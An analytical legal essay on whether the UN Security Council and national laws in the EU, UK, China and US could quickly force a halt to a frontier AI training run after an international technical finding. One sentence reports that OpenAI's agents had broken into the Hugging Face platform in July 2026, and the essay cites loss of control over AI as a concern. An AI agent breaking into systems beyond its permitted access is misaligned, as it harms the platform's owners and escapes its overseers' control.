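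Critics object that the drafters of the Charter created the Council to deal with particular crises and left general rules to treaties, which states can study and refuse. Matthew Happold argued in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003) that the Council had exceeded its powers by imposing general duties with no time limit. During the debate on resolution 1540, India complained that the Council was increasingly legislating for all states. Pakistan voted for the resolution but questioned whether a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should oversee non-proliferation.

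In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), Stefan Talmon accepted that the Council can legislate, but only so far as a threat makes it necessary. Article 39 does not limit a threat to one place or dispute, and Article 41 does not limit measures to a named state. Governments have also mostly treated the two resolutions as law and reported to the committees that monitor them, which supports the Council's case.

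Talmon's position seems right on the Charter's text, but the objection about who makes the rules would be stronger for AI. No Council member wanted to protect terrorist financiers, but a rule on frontier training would mainly affect companies in two permanent members. Those two members could write the rule to suit their own developers, and most of the states bound by it would have had no vote on it.

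Copying resolution 1540 would also leave a gap, because it defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. If the US government licensed a private AI developer's training run, the developer would arguably be acting under lawful authority, and the new resolution would not cover the developer.

### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council has discussed AI repeatedly but has not adopted a resolution on frontier training. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024. South Korea followed with an open debate in September 2025, where, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a legally binding ban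 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, which is a separate issue from training.

The most prominent meeting took place on 23 September 2026. France invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into that July. *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Amodei said misuse of AI and loss of control over it were grave enough to be questions for the Council. He suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with better evaluation and common testing standards. Altman called for international cooperation and wanted publicly accountable governments to shape the most important decisions. Neither appears to have asked for the Council to have the power to stop a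 training run.

The permanent members disagreed about the Council's role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told it to share good practice and not to establish "a global regulatory scheme". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulation and emergency response. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework and that his British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies. The meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

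Latvia presided over the Council in November 2026. Its ambassador said that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI and that this task belonged to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. The Assembly can generally only make recommendations, so this division of labour would leave no UN organ ready to order a binding halt. Latvia and Greece did set up an informal expert group on emerging threats. At the open debate of 24 November, India warned that terrorists and other non-state actors might misuse AI, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). A resolution modelled on 1540 could address that danger without applying to the large developers.

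### Iran's uranium enrichment

The Council has twice turned a technical body's position into a binding order, with very different results. In the first case, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. In September 2003 its Board of Governors called on Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, a process that can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The Board treated suspension as a voluntary step to build confidence. Iran largely complied until it resumed enrichment work in January 2006.

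The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006. In March the Council issued a statement that urged Iran to comply but created no new duty. On 31 July, 177 days after the referral, the Council adopted resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. The resolution demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment-related activity, including research and development, by 31 August. The Council invoked Article 40, which allows provisional measures that do not prejudge anyone's rights, and stated that its purpose was to make the IAEA's technical request for suspension mandatory.

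Iran refused, arguing that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a right to peaceful enrichment, but that right did not release it from a Charter obligation. The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them several times up to 2010. Iran increased its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a few hundred to about 19,000 by 2013.

Iran accepted limits only through negotiation. It agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to cut its stockpile to 300 kilograms, in return for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which replaced the earlier orders to suspend enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

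Resolution 2231 also contained an unusual procedure called *snapback*. If a participant in the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure on 28 August 2025. A draft resolution to continue the relief received only four votes, and the sanctions returned a month after the complaint. Iran, Russia and China denied that the return had any legal effect.

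### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes in response. On 14 September Russia, Syria's main ally, agreed a disarmament plan with the United States. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under the same pressure.

On 27 September 2013 the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, set deadlines for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. Hours later the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, in which it decided that Syria must comply with the whole OPCW decision. The Security Council did not give this order under Chapter VII, but it threatened Chapter VII measures if Syria disobeyed. The order was still binding on the Namibia test, because the resolution recalled members' duty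 under Article 25 to carry out Security Council decisions.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, during the civil war, and the OPCW reported their complete destruction in January 2016. But inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017. In February 2017, Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks, so the Security Council never imposed the measures it had threatened. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 undeclared sites might be linked to the programme.

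Syria's consent explains much of the difference between the cases. Before the Council voted, Syria had accepted a plan that its ally Russia had helped to write, while Iran faced an order it had already rejected. Syria also feared imminent air strikes. Its task was easier to finish and check, because inspectors could count the declared chemicals as they were loaded onto a ship, whereas Iran had to keep refraining from an activity it valued. Two cases are too few to tell which of these factors mattered most. Legal force is the least likely explanation, since both resolutions were binding.

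A halt to AI training would resemble the Iranian demand more closely, because the developer would have to keep its chips idle month after month. The Syrian case shows the risk of checking only what a government declares. Inspectors might confirm that a known training run had stopped while a second run continued in a data centre they did not know about.

### The home state's veto

In the sixty-day case, the AI body could send its finding to the Council on day 0, and nine members could put it on the agenda by day 3. France might propose a binding halt on day 10. If the United States voted against the draft, it would fail even if the other fourteen members voted in favour.

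Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of any veto to debate it, which in this case would mean by about day 24. The United States would have to defend its vote in public, but the Assembly could only recommend a halt. The developer would still have more than a month of training left and could legally continue unless its own government ordered it to stop. China could likewise veto action on a finding about a Chinese developer.

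No procedural reform is likely to change this. Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment to the Charter, so each can block an amendment that would remove its veto. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), Stokel-Walker quotes Nighat Dad, a former UN adviser on AI, who says the power to slow AI development lies with "a handful of AI companies" and the few governments that host them. A Chapter VII order can halt development in those countries only if their governments are prepared to tolerate it.

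### What the route still offers

The Council's power would be most useful against a state outside an AI treaty. Suppose the United States and China have both halted, and a developer moves its work to a country that never joined. The Council could order that country to stop the run and order every other state to cut off its chips and computing services. The two leading powers would have a strong reason to agree, because neither would want to stay idle while an outsider caught up. Other governments could fairly complain that the five permanent members were imposing a rule they could always exempt themselves from.

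The Council could also endorse a deal that the main powers had already made. Resolution 2118 came thirteen days after the American–Russian plan, fast enough to affect a sixty-day run. Endorsement would give the agreed halt priority over conflicting treaties and bind states that took no part in the talks. It would protect the United States against the charge that it had made a private promise to China that American allies need not respect.

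The Council could use the snapback device to settle the veto problem in advance. When endorsing an AI treaty, it could provide: "A halt takes effect three days after the Technical Body notifies the Council of a trigger finding, and continues for ninety days unless the Council decides otherwise." Once that resolution had passed, the United States could not block the halt alone. To lift it, the United States would need nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia or the United Kingdom. If the halt instead took effect after thirty days, the wait used for Iran, the developer would complete half of the remaining run before it had to stop.

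Without the ninety-day limit, China could use its veto to keep an American developer idle indefinitely. Even with the limit, the United States would be hard to persuade. The permanent members aimed snapback at Iran in 2015, but this clause would expose two of them to it through their own companies. Resolution 2231 also let governments decide whether to complain, so a clause that gave that decision to technical experts would go further. The United States might accept the clause because China would give up the same protection. But in 2025 Russia and China refused to recognise the return of sanctions on Iran under a procedure they had voted for ten years earlier, and either Washington or Beijing could refuse to recognise an automatic halt.

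## National laws that turn a finding into an order to a company

In the sixty-day case, the treaty binds the United States but not the developer, so an official usually needs authority under national law to order the developer to stop. How quickly the official can issue that order depends largely on how the legislature has written the law.

### Countries that apply treaties directly

In the United Kingdom and most Commonwealth countries, a treaty does not change private rights and duties until the legislature passes a statute, an approach called *dualism*. The House of Lords confirmed this in 1989, when it rejected creditors' claims that governments should pay the debts of the insolvent International Tin Council. In *monist* countries such as the Netherlands, courts can apply some treaties without such a statute. Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution extend this to decisions of international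 bodies. If the content of a decision can bind everyone, the decision takes effect on publication and prevails over conflicting Dutch statutes.

Monism saves less time than one might expect, because a clause such as "each Party shall halt a training run in its territory" requires a result from a government and lets it choose the means. A Dutch judge who applied the clause to a company would have to invent the deadline, the inspection powers and the penalty. A drafter who wanted a directly enforceable rule would write "No person shall continue a training run after the Board publishes a finding that applies to it." Even then, prosecutors would almost certainly need a criminal statute. The United States mixes monism and dualism.

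### Four ways to write the law

A legislature can connect a finding to a developer in four main ways:

1. It can pass a new law after each finding: "The developer named in the Schedule shall halt the training run described there."
2. It can give a minister a standing power: "Where the Board has made a trigger finding, the Minister may order any person to halt the training run."
3. It can adopt findings automatically: "A trigger finding has the force of law from the time the developer receives notice of it."
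4. It can require a licence for large runs: "This licence lapses 24 hours after the licensee receives notice of a trigger finding."

Passing a law each time gives parliament the most control, and it can be done quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the British Parliament passed an Act in a single day that let ministers order a steel company to keep its blast furnaces running. But few governments could rely on acting that fast, and the developer could keep training while legislators argued. The effects of a delay are also hard to undo, because ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips and, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted them all. A law passed on day 61 could ban the use of the finished model, but other governments would have no good way to check that every copy had been deleted.

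A minister can use a standing power to order a halt within days. The word "may" in the sample lets the minister decline, so a finding that binds the state is only advisory domestically. Changing "may" to "shall" removes that discretion, although some legislators will object that the minister would merely be signing a foreign body's decision. Parliament can keep some control without delaying the halt by providing that the order lapses unless members approve it within 28 days. The developer can challenge both the finding and the minister's procedure in court.

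When a statute adopts an international finding automatically, there is no ministerial decision to challenge, so the developer would have to challenge the statute itself. It could argue that the legislature had given lawmaking power to a foreign body, which some constitutions restrict, or that nobody could tell in advance what the law would forbid. The second argument is fairly weak if the statute names the trigger and requires notice.

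Under a licensing law, a developer has no right to train without a licence. If the licence lapses, the developer must persuade a judge to restore it, which is usually harder than getting an order suspended. The developer also accepted the licence's conditions before spending its money, which weakens any claim for compensation. But an agency must license every large run to prepare for a halt that may never happen, and runs below the licensing threshold are not covered. The best arrangement is probably to license large runs and give a minister standing power to halt smaller ones.

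| Technique | Likely delay after a finding | Parliament's control | What the developer can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law each time | Days at best, often months | Full, for each halt | The law, especially if it names one company |
| Standing power | Days | Can approve or cancel the order afterwards | The minister's decision, and perhaps the finding |
| Automatic adoption | Hours | Only when it passes the statute | The statute, and perhaps the finding |
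| Licence that lapses | 24 hours in the sample | Only when it sets up the scheme | The licence condition, and perhaps the finding |

### Chemical weapons laws

Treaties can oblige states to legislate before anything goes wrong. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make it a crime for people and companies to do what the Convention forbids states to do, including for its nationals abroad. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that parties must then tell the OPCW what they have done. The OPCW checks for a minimum set of "initial measures", including definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions and penalties.

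The Convention entered into force in 1997. The table combines figures from OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) and OPCW (2022).

| Parties with | 2013 | 2022 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some implementing law | 142 | 158 | 166 |
| Law covering all initial measures | 107 | 122 | 130 |
| No law reported | 47 | 35 | 27 |

Twenty-eight years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 63 of its 193 parties had not reported a complete set of basic laws. The figures come from governments' own reports, and if a government doesn't reply, the OPCW generally carries its old entry forward. Only 9 of the 27 parties without a reported law answered the latest request for information.

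A change to the Convention's list of chemicals is a closer parallel to a trigger finding. In November 2019 the parties added new nerve agents, including the Novichok group, to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled part of the list. The change bound every party from 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW notified them. More than five years later, the OPCW had recorded the change in the national law of only 82 of the 193 parties. Another 12 were still amending their laws, and the remaining 99 had either not acted or not reported.

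Some of that delay came from how countries had drafted their laws. Some countries copy the Convention's list into a statute, a regulation or a national control list, and someone has to update the copy when the Convention's list changes. Others refer directly to the Convention's list, so a change can take effect domestically without further action. Of these methods, only the last, called automatic adoption, could keep up with a sixty-day run.

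The average across 193 countries probably exaggerates the problem for AI, because few countries host the largest training runs. But a developer facing a halt would have good reason to look for a country without a halt law. An AI treaty could require each government to have its halt law in force before it can ratify, or at least before it can vote.

### How hard a government must try

A government can pass a good law and still fail to control a company. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS considered this problem in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The request originated with Nauru, a small Pacific state that was planning to sponsor a seabed mining company and worried about what it would owe if the company caused damage.

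The Law of the Sea Convention gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors obey the rules. The Chamber read this as a duty of *due diligence*, under which the state must use adequate means and make its best possible efforts but does not have to guarantee that they comply. Under a *duty of result*, the state would be in breach whenever a contractor disobeyed, however hard the government had tried to prevent it.

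Suppose the American developer pretends to halt on day 5 but secretly continues the run in another data centre. If the treaty requires each party to "ensure" that developers halt, the United States is in breach only if it supervised the developer badly. If the treaty requires each party to halt the run, the United States is in breach as long as the run continues.

Due diligence as the Chamber described it is still fairly demanding. The standard rises with the risk of the activity and can change with new knowledge. A state must also act on plausible signs of danger when the scientific evidence is incomplete, so a government would find it difficult to ignore a trigger finding merely because the tests were imperfect.

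The Chamber also held that a sponsoring state must adopt laws and regulations, and should keep them in force while the mining contract lasts. A private agreement with the company is not enough, partly because it may be secret and other states could not rely on it. By the same reasoning, a government could not satisfy an AI treaty just by collecting voluntary promises from its developers.

Alongside due diligence, the Chamber listed *direct obligations*, which the state must perform itself whatever the contractor does. One is to ensure that contractors provide guarantees in case the Authority issues an emergency order. A state that fails to meet a direct obligation cannot escape liability by showing that it took reasonable steps to control the contractor.

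An AI treaty could divide the duty in a similar way: "Each Party shall issue a halt order within 48 hours of a finding, and shall take all measures necessary to ensure that the developer complies." Issuing the order would be a duty of result, because the government controls whether it is issued, while securing compliance would be a duty of due diligence, because the government may not fully control the developer. Governments would probably accept this more readily than an absolute promise about what private companies will do. But a developer might finish a dangerous model even though its government had done everything required, and no state would have broken the treaty.

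### The European Union's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, an expert warning can already lead to measures against a developer. The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies to companies in all 27 member states without separate national statutes. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a scientific panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that such a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for "systemic risk". An alert needs at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That would be 31 votes on a full panel of 60.

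An alert is advisory, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter. *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but a recital explains an EU law and cannot override an article. A foreign or international body has no formal role here, but the panel could cite such a body's findings among its reasons.

The next step is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission may request a developer to do three things:

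- comply with its basic obligations under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request made under this power. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

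None of this clearly applies to a model still in training. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The model in the sixty-day case has no customers, and if its developer uses it to automate AI research, that use is also research. The measures in the third group also require an existing product, because a company cannot withdraw something it has never supplied.

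There are also arguments that the EU AI Act's rules apply before a model is released. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, and the developer can learn this before training ends. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). *Recital 97* states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It limits the research exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, so a developer that also used an unfinished model to run its paid services might lose the exclusion. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing on the market if that use is essential to a service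 for others.

These arguments support some supervision before release, but they are a weak basis for an order to stop training. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Even if it can, Article 93 does not mention halting a training run. The best basis in the text for such an order is the power to request risk reduction, which might cover further training of a model already on sale. The developer could also offer to pause such training, and the Commission could make that offer binding by decision. A new model on its first training run in California would most likely remain outside the Act until the developer brought it to Europe.

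The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and its only reported uses of them since then have been requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluations, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A request for information does not establish a breach, and it is several steps away from a request to withdraw a model.

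### The United Kingdom

Britain can quickly put Security Council decisions into law. Under the United Nations Act 1946, if the Council calls on the government to apply measures under Article 41 of the UN Charter, ministers can make an Order in Council, a form of executive legislation. The order can contain whatever seems "necessary or expedient" to apply the measures, including criminal penalties. Ministers must lay it before Parliament, but the Act does not require a vote.

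If the Council ordered every state to halt a class of training runs, this procedure could bind a London developer within days. However, the 1946 Act mentions only Article 41, and the resolution that ordered Iran to suspend enrichment relied on Article 40, so a halt order based on the same article might fall outside the Act. Judges also read the power narrowly where basic rights are at stake, as the Supreme Court did in *Ahmed* in 2010.

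No similar general power exists for the decisions of other treaty bodies. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, which ministers now normally use for UN sanctions, also covers "any other international obligation", but outside UN obligations it allows only certain kinds of sanctions, such as those on finance, trade, travel and shipping. These sanctions are meant to isolate foreign governments and people, and are very poorly suited to a British company training a model in Britain.

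Parliament therefore usually legislates treaty by treaty. It passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, a month before the United Kingdom ratified the Convention. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* shows that officials still work with the OPCW under that Act. An AI treaty would need its own Act, ideally also passed shortly before ratification.

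Without such a law, UK ministers might try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The Act's definition of damage to human welfare lists harms such as deaths, homelessness and disrupted supplies of food or energy. The ability to automate AI research could lead to such harms but is not one of them, so a developer whose model was found to have it would have a credible argument that there was no emergency yet.

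### China

China's constitution does not settle whether courts can apply treaties directly. Some statutes have required judges to do so in civil and commercial cases, but the government usually carries out public duties through domestic laws and regulations. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to take appropriate measures to carry out its treaties, but doing so must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. Another state might worry about how Beijing would use that condition after a finding against a Chinese developer.

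Article 35 of the same law sets out a separate procedure for binding Security Council sanctions. The Foreign Ministry publishes a notice, ministries and provincial governments carry it out, and organisations and individuals in China must comply. As in Britain, the procedure does not extend to other treaty bodies.

China's best-known AI rules, the interim measures on generative AI, would not stop a training run. The measures, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude developers that do not offer any. This exclusion leaves much the same gap as the EU's definition.

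Broader Chinese laws probably fill this gap. The Data Security Law of 2021 covers the use and processing of data, which includes training, and allows a national security review of any processing that may affect national security. The review decision is final. The Science and Technology Progress Law bans research that endangers national security or harms the public interest, and research ethics rules from 2023 let review committees suspend or end a project. None of these laws mentions an AI capability or a foreign body's finding. Officials would have to fit the finding into existing legal categories, which should not be hard if the leadership wants to stop the training run.

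A Chinese developer would also have little chance of delaying a halt in court. Security review decisions are final, and the Administrative Litigation Law excludes lawsuits over acts of state in foreign affairs. The government could classify a halt required by a treaty as such an act.

These powers would serve the other parties less well, because they leave the decision with Chinese officials, who can also deal with a company informally. If an official privately told a developer to stop, the US government might never see the instruction. The Seabed Disputes Chamber raised a similar objection to private sponsorship agreements, which outsiders cannot check. A treaty could require each halt order to be public and to specify the training run, the data centre and the deadline for stopping the chips.

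## The legal route in the United States

The developer in the sixty-day case is American, as are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other leading AI companies, so a halt would depend on American law more than on any other country's. US courts have ruled on whether international decisions have legal force inside the country, and in the two leading cases the side that relied on the international decision lost.

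### The Avena judgment in Texas

In June 1993, José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States since early childhood, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. A Texas court sentenced him to death. The police never told him that he could ask them to notify the Mexican consulate, a right he had under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations.

Mexico took the matter to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In its *Avena* judgment of 31 March 2004, the ICJ found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. It ordered the United States to provide "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, "by means of its own choosing". In a memorandum of February 2005, President George W. Bush declared that state courts would give effect to the judgment. A week later, his government gave notice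 that it was leaving the protocol under which Mexico had sued. Texas's highest criminal court still refused to reopen Medellín's case, because it regarded neither the judgment nor the memorandum as binding federal law.

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), agreed with Texas by six votes to three. Nobody disputed that the United States owed Mexico compliance, but the parties disagreed about whether American judges had to enforce the ICJ's judgment. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions in its own cases. Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, and noted that the article does not use the words "shall" or "must." The Charter's only remedy for a breach is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts reasoned that if ICJ judgments applied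 automatically in American courts, the veto would be pointless, and the President and Senate would have given up the option of not complying, which they meant to keep.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the presence or absence of explicit words in a treaty proved very little, and wanted judges to look at the context of each judgment. He worried about the ruling's effect on some 70 other treaties with similar clauses. Roberts replied that under Breyer's approach senators could never be sure what they were voting for. Breyer had a point about old treaties, whose drafters were writing for many legal systems and had little reason to think about American courts. Anyone drafting an AI treaty now, however, can know in advance that American courts may look for explicit words.

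Bush's memorandum failed as well. Under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an act and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will. The U.S. Supreme Court put the memorandum in the weakest category. The Senate had consented to these treaties on the understanding that they had no domestic force of their own, so the President could not give them that force on his own. He could still comply by other lawful means.

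The secretary of state and the attorney general then asked Texas, on 17 June 2008, to take the steps necessary to give effect to *Avena*. On 16 July the ICJ ordered the United States to prevent the execution of Medellín and four others until they had received their review, according to Amnesty International (2008). Amnesty International's *Mexican national executed in Texas* (2008) reports that on 4 August the state parole board voted unanimously against a reprieve and Governor Rick Perry refused a 30-day stay. JURIST's *Texas executes Mexico national in face of ICJ order* (2008) reports that Texas executed Medellín the following evening, after the Supreme Court narrowly declined to intervene.

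In January 2009 the International Court of Justice found unanimously that the execution had breached its July order. *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 31 March 2004* (2009) adds that obstacles in domestic law could not release the United States from its duty, and that a state whose chosen method fails must quickly find one that works. But it also notes that *Avena* nowhere required American courts to apply the judgment directly. The two courts therefore agreed about the law to a surprising extent. The United States had a duty to comply, but no one in the country who was willing to carry it out had the legal power to do so.

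In the sixty-day case, a treaty under which each party "undertakes to comply" with the Board's findings would run into the same problem. "Shall" would be better, but the Senate often attaches a declaration that a treaty is not directly enforceable, and courts would almost certainly respect it. Unlike Bush, the President would not have to override state law, since no state law requires a developer to keep training, but he would still need legal authority to give orders to a private company. President Truman lacked such authority when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown* 55 days later.

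### Decisions made after ratification

*Avena* was a court judgment about past conduct. A trigger finding is closer to the decisions that parties make while carrying out a treaty. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered one such decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

The Montreal Protocol banned methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, in industrialised countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed to permit. The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, met again in March 2004, and allowed 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be new production and the rest had to come from existing stocks. Under the decision, each country also "should ensure" that it met certain conditions, such as producing more only if its stocks were insufficient.

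The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. It did not disclose the size of the American stockpile, which seems to have been at least as large as the year's allowance. It also let other users draw on it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that the Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only if they were consistent with the Protocol, so the parties' conditions were part of American law.

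The court disagreed. It called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree" and held that the later decisions filled gaps in the Protocol instead of interpreting its words. It gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany whose delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and said nobody would think that limit had become American law. The parties had also met again after the EPA issued its rule and did not complain, so the court concluded that they saw their decisions as political commitments, enforceable by negotiation.

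A constitutional concern lay behind this reading. If the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. According to Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), this passage interested commentators most. The court chose an interpretation that let it avoid deciding whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional, and Judge Harry Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the holding was "precise and limited".

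The ruling also left open a useful route, in which Congress accepts some future international decisions in advance. Congress did this when it wrote the Protocol into the Clean Air Act, defining it to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", which are binding changes to the Protocol's timetables. Both sides agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments. Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide, telling the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter.

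An AI statute could accept trigger findings as the Clean Air Act accepts adjustments. Congress's own rule would apply once a model was found to have reached a trigger already written into the statute. Since the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court has let Congress make a law depend on a later finding of fact. A treaty that left the Board to work out "appropriate restrictions" after ratification would look much more like the speed limit.

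### Four existing powers

If no such statute exists on day 0, the President can try to stop the run under at least four other laws.

The **United Nations Participation Act** comes closest on its face, because it exists to carry out international decisions. It applies "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law", and under the text on OFAC's *United Nations Participation Act* page it allows the government to confiscate equipment involved in a wilful violation, which would presumably include chips. But the Security Council must first have decided on measures under Article 41 of the UN Charter, so a finding by a treaty body is not enough. The President may then regulate "economic relations" and communications between the United States and "any foreign country or any national thereof". A training run by an American company in Texas does not in itself involve such relations. A government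 lawyer would try to rely on the words that follow, "or involving any property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", but these seem to cover dealings with foreigners that involve American property rather than every use of a chip.

The President can use the **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** (IEEPA) without a Security Council decision, but must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The President can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national "has any interest". A dangerous model in Texas is a domestic threat. The government could reply that the danger comes from a race with Chinese developers, and that foreign investors own part of the company, but both arguments are strained.

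Recent experience suggests that courts would read the President's powers under IEEPA narrowly. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize the President to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The vote was six to three, and the opinion distinguished the power to "regulate" imports from the power to tax, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains. A halt is easier to justify than a tariff in one respect, because the Act includes the verb "prohibit". The harder problem is that the training run mostly lacks the foreign connection that the tariffs had.

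IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in blocking President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A developer might claim the same protection for its model. TURBOFAC's *United Nations Participation Act of 1945* (1945) notes that the Participation Act has no such exemption, so a president acting on a Security Council decision would be wise to cite both laws.

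The **Defense Production Act** clearly reaches domestic companies. It lets the President give defence contracts priority over other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary "to promote the national defense". Congress wrote the Act to get goods produced, so it would be a poor fit for an order to leave chips idle. A president could more plausibly place a priority order for computing time and fill the developer's data centre with government work for two months. That would stop the training run without a halt order, but it would be expensive for the government and last only as long as the work did, and a court might treat it as a disguised halt order. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it, so an AI treaty could not depend on it.

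**Export controls** under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 cover "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of goods, software and technology. The regulations define an in-country transfer as one "within the same foreign country". A company that uses its own chips in Texas does none of these things. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign engineer inside the United States does count as an export, so officials could make it very hard for the developer to keep its foreign staff on the project. This could slow the run, but the American staff could finish it.

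None of the four is a dependable basis for a halt. Courts have also become wary of new uses of old statutes. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, and stopping the country's most advanced AI project would surely qualify. A president might act anyway and hope that the lawsuit takes more than sixty days, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend the order within hours.

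### Bills, state laws and the White House Accord

Congress appears to have passed no law that would fill this gap. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to join a federal testing programme, and would fine those that deployed a system without joining. The penalty is tied to deployment, so a developer could complete a training run before it applied.

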